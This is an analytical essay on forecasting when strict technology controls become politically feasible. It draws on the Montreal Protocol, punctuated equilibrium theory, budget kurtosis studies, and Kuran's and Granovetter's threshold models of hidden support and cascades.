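# Forecasting Sudden Shifts in the Political Feasibility of Strict Technology Controls

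## What counts as a sudden shift, and what it would mean to forecast one

Strict technology controls are binding rules that ban, cap, pause or license a technology or a risky activity, at real cost to those who profit from it. Most proposals for such rules fail. A sudden shift is the rare case in which a proposal goes from the political fringe to law within about two years. Expectations at the time can be a poor guide to the outcome. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator of the treaty to protect the ozone layer, recalled in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) that when talks began in late 1986, "few gamblers would have wagered that they could succeed". Governments signed the treaty in September 1987.

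Several other episodes look broadly similar. The nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima led some governments, but not others, to restrict or abandon nuclear power. The US Congress passed sweeping financial rules after the accounting scandals of 2001, and again after the banking crisis of 2008. In early 2020, governments around the world closed schools, businesses and borders to slow COVID-19. More recently, governments have begun to set minimum ages for social media accounts. The outcome for strict controls on advanced AI is still open.

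### Feasibility as a dated probability

People who call a policy "politically infeasible" seldom say by when or how sure they are, but a forecaster must say both. For a forecaster, political feasibility is the probability that a government enacts a particular policy by a particular date, given who holds power and what they want. A forecaster would therefore replace "Parliament will never ban it", which has no date on which to check it, with a statement like "there is a 3% chance that Parliament bans it by the end of 2028", which can be tested for accuracy alongside many others like it.

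In *The Prediction of Political Feasibility*, a paper from the American research institute RAND, Dror (1969) already treated feasibility as a probability distribution for each policy alternative. Dror thought feasibility depended on the capacities and intentions of the main actors, on public opinion and on the rules of the game. To get numbers, Dror turned to the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates in rounds and revise them after seeing one another's answers.

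Many philosophers reject this definition. David Estlund's reason is that it is easy to dance like a chicken in front of your boss, and you will almost certainly never do it. If "feasible" means "likely", a government that could easily pass a good law but does not care to can plead infeasibility. Estlund therefore calls an action feasible when a person would tend to succeed if they tried and did not give up. Carey (2025), in *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility*, settles the dispute by asking what the judgement is for. Estlund's version suits the allocation of blame, Carey argues, but anyone making a prediction needs the actual probability, and that includes the chance that anybody tries at all:

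P(enacted by the date) = P(someone with the power to do it tries) × P(success, if they try)

Suppose a prime minister with a large majority has a 2% chance of wanting a ban before the next election, and a 90% chance of passing it if they do. The ban's feasibility is 0.02 × 0.9, or 1.8%. Another ban might have a minister who is 90% likely to push it and a hostile legislature with a 2% chance of passing it, so its feasibility today is also 1.8%. But the first ban's feasibility would rise to 90% if the prime minister alone decided to pursue it.

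Some policy assessments define feasibility differently. Jewell and Cherp (2023), in *The feasibility of climate action*, keep "probable" for what is likely given people's actual choices, and use "feasible" for the wider set of things that are "do-able under realistic assumptions". In their example, Anna will probably cross a lake if she has a boat she can sail and needs something from the far shore. If she has the boat and is still learning to sail, crossing is merely feasible. They want to avoid telling policymakers that an option is infeasible when the policymakers could make it feasible themselves. That seems right for advisers, but a forecaster has to count policymakers' wishes among the facts the forecast depends on.

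The most common mistake about political feasibility is probably to confuse it with desirability. In *On the political feasibility of climate change mitigation pathways*, Jewell and Cherp complain that writers dwell on the benefits of climate action and the motives for it, when they should ask what burden each step places on particular actors and whether those actors can bear it. Their later review cites a 2014 analysis by Jenkins, which put the highest carbon price that American businesses and households would tolerate at about one hundredth of the estimated social cost of carbon, the price economists consider best.

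Technical feasibility is also different from political feasibility. Jewell and Cherp judged it technically possible to keep warming below 1.5°C, but the political and economic costs already looked too high for the time available. Popularity helps a measure pass, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. By Benedick's account, most governments and peoples were unaware of the ozone problem or indifferent to it, but the treaty was still adopted. A popular bill can fail because a committee chair never schedules a vote.

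A consensus that something is impossible does not make it impossible, either. E-International Relations' *Political Feasibility* gives the example of a world in which everyone believes the earth is flat and therefore wrongly believes that nobody can sail around it. In politics, though, believing that something is impossible makes it less likely, because a legislator who thinks a bill is doomed will not spend a year on it. Carey has a related worry, that overly pessimistic predictions steer people away from better outcomes that were open to them.

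### The Overton window

Commentators often describe sudden shifts with the Overton window, the range of policies that a politician can safely support at a given time. Joseph Overton, a senior vice president at the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, developed the idea in the mid-1990s, partly to explain what think tanks were for. Russell (2006), in the center's earliest published account for general readers, compares the possible policies on an issue to points on an upright yardstick, with an extreme at each end. Only one stretch of the yardstick is politically possible, and proposals outside it fail. Overton's usual example was schooling in Michigan, where a politician in the 1980s could back small changes to home schooling but could not seriously contemplate charter schools, which were well established by 2006.

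The Overton window is fine as a description but hard to use for forecasting. In its own explainer, the Mackinac Center takes the former federal ban on alcohol sales as a sign that Prohibition was inside the window at the time. Anyone who infers the window's position from the law in this way can explain a law after it passes but can't predict it, because they need to know whether the law passed to know where the window was.

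A predictive version would need a way to find the window's edges before the vote and to estimate how fast they move. The center attributes most movement to slow changes in values and norms, and only rarely to a courageous politician. That explanation fits poorly with a treaty that most observers still dismissed months before governments signed it. Perhaps windows sometimes jump, but a predictive version would then have to explain why.

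### Four stages that leave a paper trail

A forecaster can do without the window and ask which of four observable stages a policy has reached.

| Stage | What marks it | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Fringe | No governing party, responsible minister or committee chair supports the policy | Manifestos, ministers' speeches, committee agendas |
| On the official agenda | At least one of them supports it publicly or starts formal work on it | Consultation papers, hearings, negotiating mandates |
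| Enacted | The legislature or other authority has adopted the final text (for a treaty, governments have signed it) | Statute books, signed orders, treaty texts |
| In force | The rule binds the people it covers | Commencement dates, ratification records |

The time between stages varies widely. The ozone treaty entered into force in January 1989, as Benedick told the American Physical Society in 2001, about sixteen months after governments signed it. An emergency order can bind people the day a minister signs it. Two forecasters who have not agreed on which stage they are forecasting can therefore both claim to have been right.

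A policy that experts consider unlikely is also not necessarily a fringe one. The US Secretary of State had put Benedick in charge of negotiating a treaty in 1985, so controls of some kind were already on the US government's official agenda while observers dismissed them. The European Community, meanwhile, was the main opponent, so the stage has to be judged separately for each government.

A rule in force may not last. Cherry (2001), in *Crisis of Public Utility Deregulation And the Unrecognized Welfare State*, distinguishes between the political conditions for adopting a policy, the political conditions for sustaining it, and whether the businesses involved can survive it. California's adoption of electricity deregulation was followed by rolling blackouts, bankrupt utilities and government bailouts.

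### Why memory will not do

The judgement that a policy was fringe has to come from documents of the time, because hindsight bias makes memory unreliable. Once people know how something turned out, they cannot remember how uncertain they were before. *Hindsight Bias* (2012), a research review, counts more than 800 scholarly papers on the bias, in settings that include labor disputes, terrorist attacks and medical diagnoses.

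Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, ran the founding experiment on hindsight bias, using President Nixon's 1972 trips to Peking and Moscow. Before the trips, people estimated the probability of various outcomes, such as a meeting between Nixon and Chairman Mao. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence gives the numbers as 119 subjects and fifteen possible outcomes. Afterwards the experimenters asked them to recall their estimates, and the answers drifted towards what had happened. According to *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (2016), people who had thought a meeting with Mao unlikely remembered having thought it likely. When an event fails to occur, people also remember giving it lower odds than they did.

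This is a serious problem for anyone studying sudden shifts. Officials remember a ban that passed as inevitable, and the signs that preceded it as clearer than they were. They remember a ban that failed as hopeless and forget that some of the same signs were there. Fischhoff later warned that people who underestimate the surprises of the past give their theories "inordinately weak tests". The essay *Hindsight bias*, from the online series *Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions*, quotes this warning and concludes that people have to write their predictions down in advance.

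Benedick's recollection calls for the same caution, because he gave the two speeches fourteen and eighteen years after the signing, and a negotiator has good reason to remember long odds. Hindsight bias would not explain his surprise, since it would tend to make him remember the treaty as likely. Still, press reports or diplomatic cables from 1986 would be better evidence than either speech.

### Whether, when and in what form

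A forecaster may be asked whether a control will come, when, and in what form. People argue most about whether it will come, but without a deadline, a prediction that it will can never be proved wrong. Answering "when" requires probabilities for several dates, such as 5% by the end of next year, 15% within three years and 40% within ten. The question of form includes whether the control is a ban, a cap, a pause or a license, and what exemptions it has. The form often matters more to the affected companies than the date.

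Mitchell (1995), in *CFCs and Other Ozone Depleting Substances*, built a classroom exercise that separates the timing of an agreement from its form. Students at the University of Oregon received a timeline of the ozone negotiations with five points marked A to E instead of dates. Using evidence about science, industry, campaigners, governments and the press, they had to say at which point theory would have led them to predict binding cuts in CFCs, and at which point a complete phase-out. Even students who remembered the real dates had to show that their reasoning would have led to them. The exercise is a clever but partial guard against hindsight, because every student knew that an agreement had come, so it doesn't test whether they could have predicted that there would be one.

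*Predicting the outcomes of policy diffusion from U.S. states to federal law* (2018) uses a more mechanical method to forecast a range of dates. The method repeatedly takes random resamples of the dates on which US states adopted a policy. It also randomly varies the threshold that state adoptions must reach before national action follows. The combined runs form a probabilistic forecast. The method needs a series of earlier adoptions to resample, which a policy still on the fringe everywhere does not have.

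A forecast can also be conditional, estimating what would pass if a crisis came. Suppose a serious accident has a 10% chance of happening in the next two years, and that a ban would have a 50% chance of passing after an accident and a 1% chance without one. The overall probability is 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.01, or about 6%. A forecaster can therefore be right to call the ban unlikely overall and still give it even odds after an accident. A lot of talk about political impossibility seems to come from people who have only the 1% case in mind and have not considered what could pass after an accident.

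The conditional question is also about what form the controls would take. In a policy window, the political scientist John Kingdon's term for a short period in which a stuck proposal can pass, legislators are likely to use whatever somebody has already drafted. Milton Friedman, in a line that Russell quotes, saw the job as keeping alternatives available "until the politically impossible becomes politically inevitable". Conditional predictions are hard to score, though, because if no accident happens, nobody finds out whether 50% was a good estimate.

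### Base rates, reference classes and signals

Three terms from forecasting are useful for putting numbers on any of this.

- A reference class is the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate. Example: every bill to ban a consumer product in one legislature over thirty years, including the ones nobody remembers.
- A base rate is how often an outcome occurs in a class of similar cases. Example: if 4 of 200 such bills became law within two years, the base rate is 2%.
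- A signal is something observable before enactment that is more common ahead of shifts than otherwise. Example: a large manufacturer drops its opposition, provided manufacturers do that more often before bans than before bills that die.

Forecasters who start from a base rate are taking what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called the outside view. They set aside the details of the case at hand and look at the statistics of similar ones. The inside view starts from the details, but Jewell and Cherp point out that adding detail to a scenario can make people more confident in it without making it more realistic.

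The usual objection to the outside view is that the future will differ from the past. Jewell and Cherp reply that the forces people expect to change the future, such as strong policies and falling costs, were already present in the past cases. That is a reasonable answer for energy technologies, where there are plenty of cases. Strict controls are rarer, so a forecast depends more on the choice of reference class. Jewell and Cherp concede that there is no fail-safe way to choose one, and suggest only looking for the same kind of process in a similar context.

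A forecaster in 1986 might have used earlier environmental agreements as the reference class for a preventive global treaty. If Benedick is right that those agreements all responded to harm that had already occurred, the base rate was zero. But zero successes in a small class is weak evidence. If the true chance were 10%, ten cases would still produce no successes about a third of the time.

Forecasters can overcorrect by expecting sudden shifts too often. Brookings' *Overcoming Presentism* rightly warns against assuming that whatever is happening now will keep happening. It lists changes that surprised experts, including the Soviet collapse, the 2008 crash, the Arab Spring and Britain's vote to leave the European Union, but not the far more numerous occasions when experts expected no change and were right. Signals drawn only from famous successes have the same flaw. A manufacturer's change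 of position can look like a sure sign of a coming ban if nobody counts the times when manufacturers changed position and no ban followed.

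## Why policy stands still and then jumps

Next year's policy will usually look like this year's, but occasionally it will be very different. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones tried to explain why. They named their explanation punctuated equilibrium theory, after a theory in paleontology in which species barely change for long periods and then change fast. In policy, the equilibrium is the long stretch of small adjustments, and a punctuation is a sudden, large change.

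German citizenship law shows the pattern over most of a century. *Punctuated Equilibrium Theory* (Beyer, Breunig and Radojevic, 2018) describes how a 1913 law that based citizenship on descent outlasted the Weimar Republic, the Third Reich and the Bonn Republic with only incremental changes. In 1999 parliament replaced it with a law that let children born and raised in Germany become citizens regardless of their parents' descent.

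### How the theory works

The theory starts from a shortage of attention. A president or a legislature can deal with only a few big subjects at a time. *A Model of Choice for Public Policy* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005) points out that policymakers rarely lack information, because lobbyists, think tanks and government agencies compete to supply it.

Governments cope by leaving most subjects, such as pesticides or pensions, to small groups of officials, legislators and interest groups who specialize in them. Political scientists call such a group a policy monopoly when a single interest dominates it. The monopoly depends on a policy image, a simple and widely accepted way of seeing the subject. People once associated civilian nuclear power, for example, with economic progress and technical expertise. Insiders keep other people away by presenting their subject as dull, technical or already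 solved, according to *Punctuated Equilibrium* (Cairney, 2011). They bargain among themselves and make small changes, which dampen the pressure for larger ones, a process known as negative feedback.

Political institutions add friction to policymaking. It is easier to get a hearing on a bill than a vote, and easier to get a bill through one house of Congress than through both. Suppose that demand for a rule grows by one unit a year, and that the legislature acts only when unmet demand reaches ten. Policy will stay the same for nine years, then change by ten years' worth of demand at once, even though demand grew no faster in the tenth year than before. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner et al., 2009) makes the same point about earthquakes, which result from friction and built-up pressure and don't require a sudden increase in the forces on the plates.

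Social Security, the US public pension system, followed this pattern in the 1940s, as Jones and Baumgartner describe in a draft chapter, *Policy Punctuations*. Presidents Roosevelt and Truman urged reform, advisory commissions recommended it, committees held hearings, and members of Congress introduced 54 bills in 1941 alone. Yet between the reforms of 1939 and 1950, Congress enacted only two minor changes, one for some merchant seamen and one for the survivors of veterans killed in the war. In August 1950 Truman signed a law that raised benefits by 77% and extended coverage to far more people.

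Once an issue reaches top-level politics, feedback can turn positive, with each change encouraging more change. A new policy image attracts newcomers, who mostly want to alter the status quo, and their arguments draw more attention to the issue. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) gives the example of crime in the late 1960s. Press coverage of crime, the share of Americans who called it the country's most important problem, and the number of congressional hearings on it all rose together, at a time of riots in many cities. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner and colleagues can't say which of the three measures was the main cause, so any one of them may be an unreliable early sign of policy change. They add that many issues reach the top of the agenda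 without producing major change.

A proposal's chances can also jump even if the proposal stays the same. *Policy Punctuations* describes a model by the political scientist John Padgett in which officials accept a budget increase only if they think it is both justified on its merits and acceptable in the current political climate. The two probabilities multiply, so a scandal that raises the chance of the increase being politically acceptable from 2% to 50% makes approval 25 times as likely.

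### Fat tails in the budget

Jones and Baumgartner tested the theory on government spending, which is measured every year. They took sixty categories of the US federal budget from 1947 to 2003, adjusted them for inflation, and calculated each category's annual percentage change. They then put the changes from all years into one chart.

If budgets responded to many small, independent influences, the changes would form a bell-shaped normal curve. The typical program grew steadily, by about 4% a year. But the chart of budget changes had a much taller peak than a normal curve, because so many changes were tiny, and much fatter tails, because so many were enormous. Moderate changes were unusually rare.

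The standard measure of this shape is kurtosis:

kurtosis = average of ((value − mean) / standard deviation)⁴

The fourth power makes extreme values count heavily. A normal curve has a kurtosis of 3, and statisticians call distributions with a higher kurtosis leptokurtic. Suppose 98 out of 100 budgets stay the same, one rises by 50% and one falls by 50%. The standard deviation is about 7 percentage points and the kurtosis is 50. If half the budgets instead rose by 7% and half fell by 7%, the standard deviation would be about the same, but the kurtosis would be 1.

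Many researchers now use a variant called L-kurtosis, which outliers distort less. A normal distribution has an L-kurtosis of about 0.123. Workman (2024) reports a lively debate about whether L-kurtosis captures what the theory is about.

Jones and Baumgartner simulated a government over a million periods to test whether friction alone could produce this shape. In each period, the government received a random signal drawn from a normal distribution. It responded fully to signals above a threshold and only partly to weaker ones, and the part it ignored carried over to the next period. With appreciable friction, the output always had a kurtosis above 3, but it was still less extreme than the real budget. Jones and Baumgartner attributed the difference to feedback and limited attention, which they had left out of the simulation.

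Researchers have found the same pattern in the budgets of Britain, France, Germany, Denmark, Belgium and Texas school districts. It appears in French records going back to 1820, even without the years of war and occupation. Workman describes it as common to democracies and authoritarian regimes. In *The calm before the storm*, Joly and Richter (2022) also found it outside budgets, in troop deployments, foreign aid and international trade.

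Comparing stages of policymaking is more useful to a forecaster. Baumgartner's 2009 study used 32 data series from the United States, Belgium and Denmark. Kurtosis was lowest for inputs such as elections and news coverage, higher for activities such as parliamentary questions and lawmaking, and highest for budgets. Beyer and colleagues describe a similar result from 15 American data sets. Press attention and hearings therefore move more smoothly than final decisions, so a steady rise in hearings does not mean a law is getting steadily closer.

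Budgets are an imperfect stand-in for strict controls, though, because spending can rise by 3% or by 300%, while a ban either passes or doesn't. The budget data show that governments are prone to jumps, but not how likely any particular ban is. They may not even provide a reliable rate for very large budget changes. Several studies reported that budget changes follow a power law, a mathematical rule that would let a forecaster estimate how often huge changes happen from how often medium ones do. Fatke, Breunig and Jones later urged caution about such findings in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods* (2020).

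### Patterns without dates

Baumgartner and colleagues do not claim to predict individual jumps: "We cannot foresee the timing or the outcomes of the punctuations." In *Policy Punctuations*, Jones and Baumgartner call predicting particular events and the responses to them "probably a fool's errand", at least at the current stage of the science. They do expect some policy, somewhere in the system, to be jumping almost all the time.

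This is less discouraging for a forecaster who deals in probabilities. Geophysicists cannot predict when the next earthquake on a fault will happen, but they can estimate the chance of one in the next thirty years. They base that estimate on a long record of earthquakes. A policy that has never been adopted has no such record, so its forecaster has to use the records of other policies.

### Objections to the theory

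*The Evolution of the Theoretical Foundations of Punctuated Equilibrium Theory in Public Policy* (Givel, 2010) cites studies that looked for punctuations in Pacific Northwest forest policy, state tobacco policy and federal rules on car efficiency, and found none. Givel also questions the analogy with biology, and complains that most studies tracked the tone of media coverage, while some that found no punctuation looked at what governments did.

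The complaint about media coverage doesn't apply to the budget studies, which measure government action directly. Three quiet policy areas are also compatible with a theory about the overall distribution of changes, since it implies that most areas are quiet most of the time. But then it is hard to see how any single case could count against the theory. Baumgartner and colleagues admit that the theory has become "somewhat more vague" as it has become more general.

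A more technical objection is that jumps in policy may reflect jumps in the problems that governments face. Desmarais (2019), in *Punctuated equilibrium or incrementalism in policymaking*, argues that fat tails in the distribution of policy changes are evidence of punctuated equilibrium only if changes in the inputs to policy follow a normal curve. The usual assumptions guarantee a normal curve only if the variability of the inputs is constant over time. Suppose the inputs follow a normal curve every year, but the standard deviation is 1 in nine years out of ten and 5 in the tenth. The pooled inputs then have a kurtosis of about 16, and so would the policy changes of a government that responded in exact proportion to them, without friction. Desmarais found this kind of changing variability in a major public opinion survey question.

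Jones and Baumgartner had partly anticipated Desmarais's objection. In one simulation they added together five inputs, none of them normally distributed, and the total had a kurtosis of 2.94, almost exactly that of a normal distribution. When they gave one input 80% of the weight, as a government fixated on a single indicator might, the kurtosis rose to 5.65. But each input's variability stayed constant throughout, so the simulation doesn't resolve the objection. The comparison between stages is a better reply, because news coverage, laws and budgets in one country all respond to the same events. Uneven events therefore can't easily explain why budgets jump more than news coverage does. This supports the view that friction contributes to the jumps, although it doesn't show how much of any particular jump friction caused.

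A rival model compares policy to a thermostat. Baumgartner and colleagues cite an early version, Christopher Wlezien's *The Public as Thermostat* (1995), in which policy both follows public opinion and changes it. People want a certain level of spending or regulation, and their demand for more is the gap between that level and what they have:

demand for more = level wanted − current level

In thermostatic models, public demand for stricter rules is the gap between how strict people want policy to be and how strict it is. If the public wants a level of 60 and has 50, the demand is 10. If the government then moves to 58, the demand falls to 2. Policymakers in these models respond roughly in proportion to problems and opinion, so a slowly worsening problem should lead to gradually stricter rules. Punctuated equilibrium theory instead predicts years of little change followed by a jump.

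The scarcity of moderate budget changes counts against a pure thermostat model. The fat tails also count against it, but only if problems themselves do not arrive in bursts, which was Desmarais's objection. Both models probably describe part of what governments do. Policy can adjust like a thermostat while specialists run it, then jump when an issue moves beyond their control. The thermostat model also suggests that demand for further controls will fall once a strict one has passed.

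### From a yearly chance to a ten-year chance

Whichever model is closer to the truth, extrapolation is right in most years and badly wrong in a few. Suppose a ban has a 3% chance of passing in any given year. A forecaster who predicts each year that it won't pass will be right 97% of the time, and may come to think of the ban as impossible. But the chance that it passes at some point in ten years is much higher. If p is the yearly chance and n is the number of years, then:

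P(passes within n years) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For the ban, this is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. Adding the yearly chances would give 30%, which is too high because it counts some futures more than once.

| Yearly chance | Within 2 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 3% | 6% | 14% | 26% | 46% |
| 10% | 19% | 41% | 65% | 88% |

The formula can also convert the chance over a longer period into a yearly chance. A 50% chance that a ban passes within ten years implies a yearly chance of about 7%. If one person calls a ban very unlikely and another calls it a serious possibility, they may just be thinking of different periods.

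The calculation assumes that the chance is the same every year, whatever happened before. Punctuated equilibrium theory gives good reason to doubt this. Suppose instead that the chance is 1% in each of nine years and 20% in the tenth, when the issue reaches top-level politics. The ten-year total is 1 − (0.99⁹ × 0.80), or about 27%, nearly the same as before. But a forecast of 3% every year would have been too high in nine years and far too low in the tenth. Base rates may therefore be good enough for forecasting the next ten years even when they are poor for forecasting the next one.

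### Choosing the reference class

The 3% has to be estimated from a reference class, and different classes give very different figures. The broadest class for an American forecaster is every bill in Congress. In the 2021–22 Congress, members introduced about 15,000 bills, and 362 measures became law, or about 2.4%. That rate is probably too high for a strict control, because the 362 include laws that do little more than name a post office.

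But a policy can pass even when the bill that proposed it dies, because Congress often folds the text of a failed bill into a larger one. Supporters may also introduce the same idea dozens of times. If the 54 Social Security bills of 1941 had been independent, each with a 2.4% chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass would have been 1 − 0.976⁵⁴, or 73%. None of them passed, and bills on the same subject do tend to fail together, because they face the same opponents and the same crowded agenda.

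Counting the years in which a policy could have passed is safer. Congress passed no major Social Security reform in the ten years from 1940 to 1949. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for events with a short record, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count, which gives (0 + 1) / (10 + 2), or about 8%, for 1950. That is a better forecast than the 0% from the raw count.

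Narrower classes of bills have higher passage rates. Committees hold hearings on only a minority of bills. If, for illustration, that minority were one bill in ten and included every bill that became law, the passage rate among bills with a hearing would be 24%, ten times the rate for all bills. Committee chairs tend to schedule hearings for bills that already have support, so not all of that difference would be due to the hearings.

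The 24% also applies only once a committee has announced a hearing on the policy. A fringe policy, by definition, has no committee chair behind it. If it has a 5% chance of getting a hearing in the next two years, and almost no chance of passing without one, its overall chance of passing is about 0.05 × 0.24, or 1.2%.

Bills that follow a disaster seem the most relevant class for forecasting a sudden shift, but there are few of them. Suppose three of eight comparable disasters led to a strict control within two years. The rate is 38%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 76%. The rate can change just as much depending on which disasters count as comparable. Adding ten accidents that caused similar harm but led to no law would cut it to 17%. The forecaster therefore needs to define a disaster, for example by deaths or cost, before looking up which ones led to new laws.

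## Hidden support, and the argument that such shifts must surprise us

A base rate is calculated from governments' public actions, so it may not reflect support that nobody has voiced. Suppose sixty members of a hundred-seat legislature privately favor a ban, and each stays silent because the others do. The ban looks like a fringe idea, but it might pass within weeks if a few of them spoke up. The economist Timur Kuran has argued that such hidden support makes revolutions impossible to foresee. If the argument also holds for laws, looking for early signals is mostly a waste of time.

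### Two crowds that differ by one person

Kuran's argument builds on a model from the sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), which imagines 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must riot before that person will. Thresholds differ because people differ in what they gain from rioting and in how much they fear arrest, which becomes less likely as more people riot.

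In one crowd of 100 people, the thresholds run 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51, but nobody joins the person who breaks the window.

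| Rioters so far | Willing to riot, original crowd | Willing to riot, altered crowd |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |

A riot stops growing when the number of people willing to riot equals the number already doing it. In Granovetter's notation, if r(t) is the share of the crowd rioting at time t, and F(x) is the share with a threshold of x or less, then:

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

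The altered crowd stops at one rioter. If a second person joined for any reason, the riot would grow to 100 people, as it does in the original crowd.

The result also holds when the thresholds aren't evenly spaced. Granovetter tried a bell-shaped distribution with an average threshold of 25. As the standard deviation rose towards 12.2, the final number of rioters gradually increased to about six, but just past 12.2 it jumped to nearly 100. He also simulated the original crowd with people giving extra weight to what their friends were doing, and the riot most often stopped at one person.

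### Why revolutions surprise people, according to Kuran

Kuran (1991), in *Now out of Never*, used thresholds to explain the fall of communist governments in Eastern Europe in 1989. Punctuated equilibrium theory puts sudden change down largely to friction and limited attention, while Kuran puts it down to people hiding what they want. The argument has four steps:

1. People who dislike the government pretend to support it.
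2. Their thresholds for joining the opposition are therefore invisible, even to one another.
3. Small differences in those thresholds decide whether an opposition fizzles out or sweeps the country.
4. So nobody can predict when a revolution will come, although it will look inevitable afterwards.

Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, had already worked out the individual's choice. A person who privately prefers x and publicly supports y gets:

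payoff = reputation from supporting y + integrity from being honest about x

When choosing which side to back in public, a person ignores the effect on the country, because one person hardly changes it. Suppose someone privately prefers the opposition and loses 3 units of integrity by lying about it. While nearly everyone backs the government, backing it too earns 10 units of reputation, and backing the opposition earns 2. Lying is worth 10 − 3 = 7, which is more than 2, so the person lies. If the opposition grows until backing the government earns 6 and backing the opposition earns 4, lying is worth only 3, and the person switches sides. The size of the opposition at which the person switches is their threshold.

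Kuran has good evidence that revolutions surprise even people well placed to foresee them. In September 1977, sixteen months before Iran's monarchy fell, the CIA judged the Shah's position very secure. In the spring of 1978 Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the revolution from exile, privately told associates that the Shah would survive it. Kuran also had East Germans surveyed in early 1990, and about three quarters said the previous year's revolution had taken them completely by surprise. If anything, hindsight bias would have made that figure too low.

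On this account, revolutions look inevitable in retrospect for reasons beyond ordinary hindsight. A revolution exposes grievances that people had concealed, which gives historians plenty of causes to choose from. *Now out of Never* adds that late converts claim to have opposed the old regime all along, so their testimony makes the opposition look bigger than it was.

### What people say and what they think

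People do hide their views, but the extent varies a lot. Researchers can estimate it with a list experiment. They show half the respondents three harmless statements, show the other half the same three plus a sensitive one, and ask only how many statements each person agrees with. If the averages are 1.8 and 2.2, about 40% of people agree with the sensitive statement, though nobody has had to admit it. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2017), in *Is Putin's Popularity Real?*, used this method in Russia in early 2015 and put support for Vladimir Putin at about 80%, within ten percentage points of what people told pollsters directly. So a forecaster can't assume that a government has little real support just because it punishes dissent.

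Preference falsification is Kuran's term for publicly stating a view that differs from one's private view because of social or career pressure. Pluralistic ignorance means misjudging what other people think. The two often occur together, because when people hide their views, anyone who hears only their public statements will misjudge what they think. But either can occur without the other. Members of a party may all know that their colleagues dislike the leader's policy and still vote for it out of fear, which is preference falsification alone. People who state their own views honestly can also be badly wrong about everyone else's, which is pluralistic ignorance alone.

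The difference matters because a published poll can correct pluralistic ignorance but does much less for people who fear punishment. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, surveyed about 500 young married men in Riyadh. In anonymous answers, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, and most underestimated how many others agreed. The researchers then told a random half the true figure. Of those men, 32% signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of the rest.

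A forecaster therefore wants to know what share of people support a rule publicly, what share support it privately, and what share they think support it privately. Suppose these figures are 20%, 55% and 25% in a legislature. The 35-point gap between public and private support roughly measures preference falsification, and the 30-point gap between private support and members' estimate of it measures pluralistic ignorance. Public support for this rule is much more likely to jump than support for a rule at 20% on all three measures, although both rules currently have the same public support.

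### Measuring a threshold

Kuran's claim that thresholds are invisible is partly right. Communist governments ran opinion surveys but kept the results secret. *Now out of Never* cites a Czechoslovak polling bulletin that carried a notice to researchers that it was not for the public, "which means not even for your friends and acquaintances". In the late 1980s, a state youth research institute in Leipzig recorded a steep fall in young people's loyalty to East Germany. Outside forecasters could not get this evidence of hidden discontent, a problem they rarely face in democracies.

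Having the polls is not enough, though. West German polls reproduced by GHDI, an online archive of German historical documents, show that the share of people who expected reunification in the foreseeable future rose from 7% in 1983 to 23% in 1989. That rise was not a reliable signal that reunification was near, because the share had been even higher in 1953, at 43%.

A private view is also different from a threshold. Two legislators may want the same ban equally badly, yet one will speak first while the other waits for 200 colleagues. An interviewer can ask each of them, "Would you back this if fifty others did?", but they may not know. Kurzman (2004), in *Can Understanding Undermine Explanation*, argues from the Iranian Revolution that the people involved were mostly confused and acted on their best guesses about what others would do, which could change quickly and dramatically. If that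 is typical, there may be no stable threshold to measure, which would support Kuran's conclusion about prediction but undermine the model behind it.

People's knowledge of one another may be easier to observe than their thresholds. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse* turned Kuran's theory into a computer simulation and reproduced the pattern of rare but sweeping cascades. It also found that how much each citizen knew about the state of the whole system mattered. A forecaster can at least check whether polls are public and whether dissenters can find each other.

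### How much one person matters

Granovetter's two crowds behave so differently because everyone follows their threshold exactly. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) instead simulated people who usually followed their thresholds but sometimes acted a little early, held back, or dropped out again. On average they deviated about 3% of the time, mostly when the number acting was close to their threshold. Someone with a threshold of 2 who saw one person acting would join 45% of the time, so a single gap in the thresholds no longer stopped everybody.

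Macy and Evtushenko found that slightly erratic individuals made large groups more predictable at Granovetter's critical point, where thresholds average 25 with a standard deviation of 12.2. When people followed their thresholds exactly, a quarter of the groups of 100 ended with nearly everyone acting and the rest failed. When people were slightly erratic, essentially every group of 100 reached full participation within 25 rounds, and groups of 1,000 did so in 10. Groups of ten stayed unpredictable, because a single unusual member makes more difference in a small group and fewer people are available to act early by chance.

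So Kuran's premise that small differences are decisive is too strong for large groups that are already keen to act. It is more accurate for groups in which few people are willing to go first. In those groups, Macy and Evtushenko's erratic individuals sometimes started a cascade that would otherwise never have begun, and the outcome became less certain. Macy and Evtushenko suggest that this could explain the Arab Spring and the Soviet collapse. The potential supporters of a fringe policy are probably a group of this kind, because by definition nobody in a position of power has been the first to back it.

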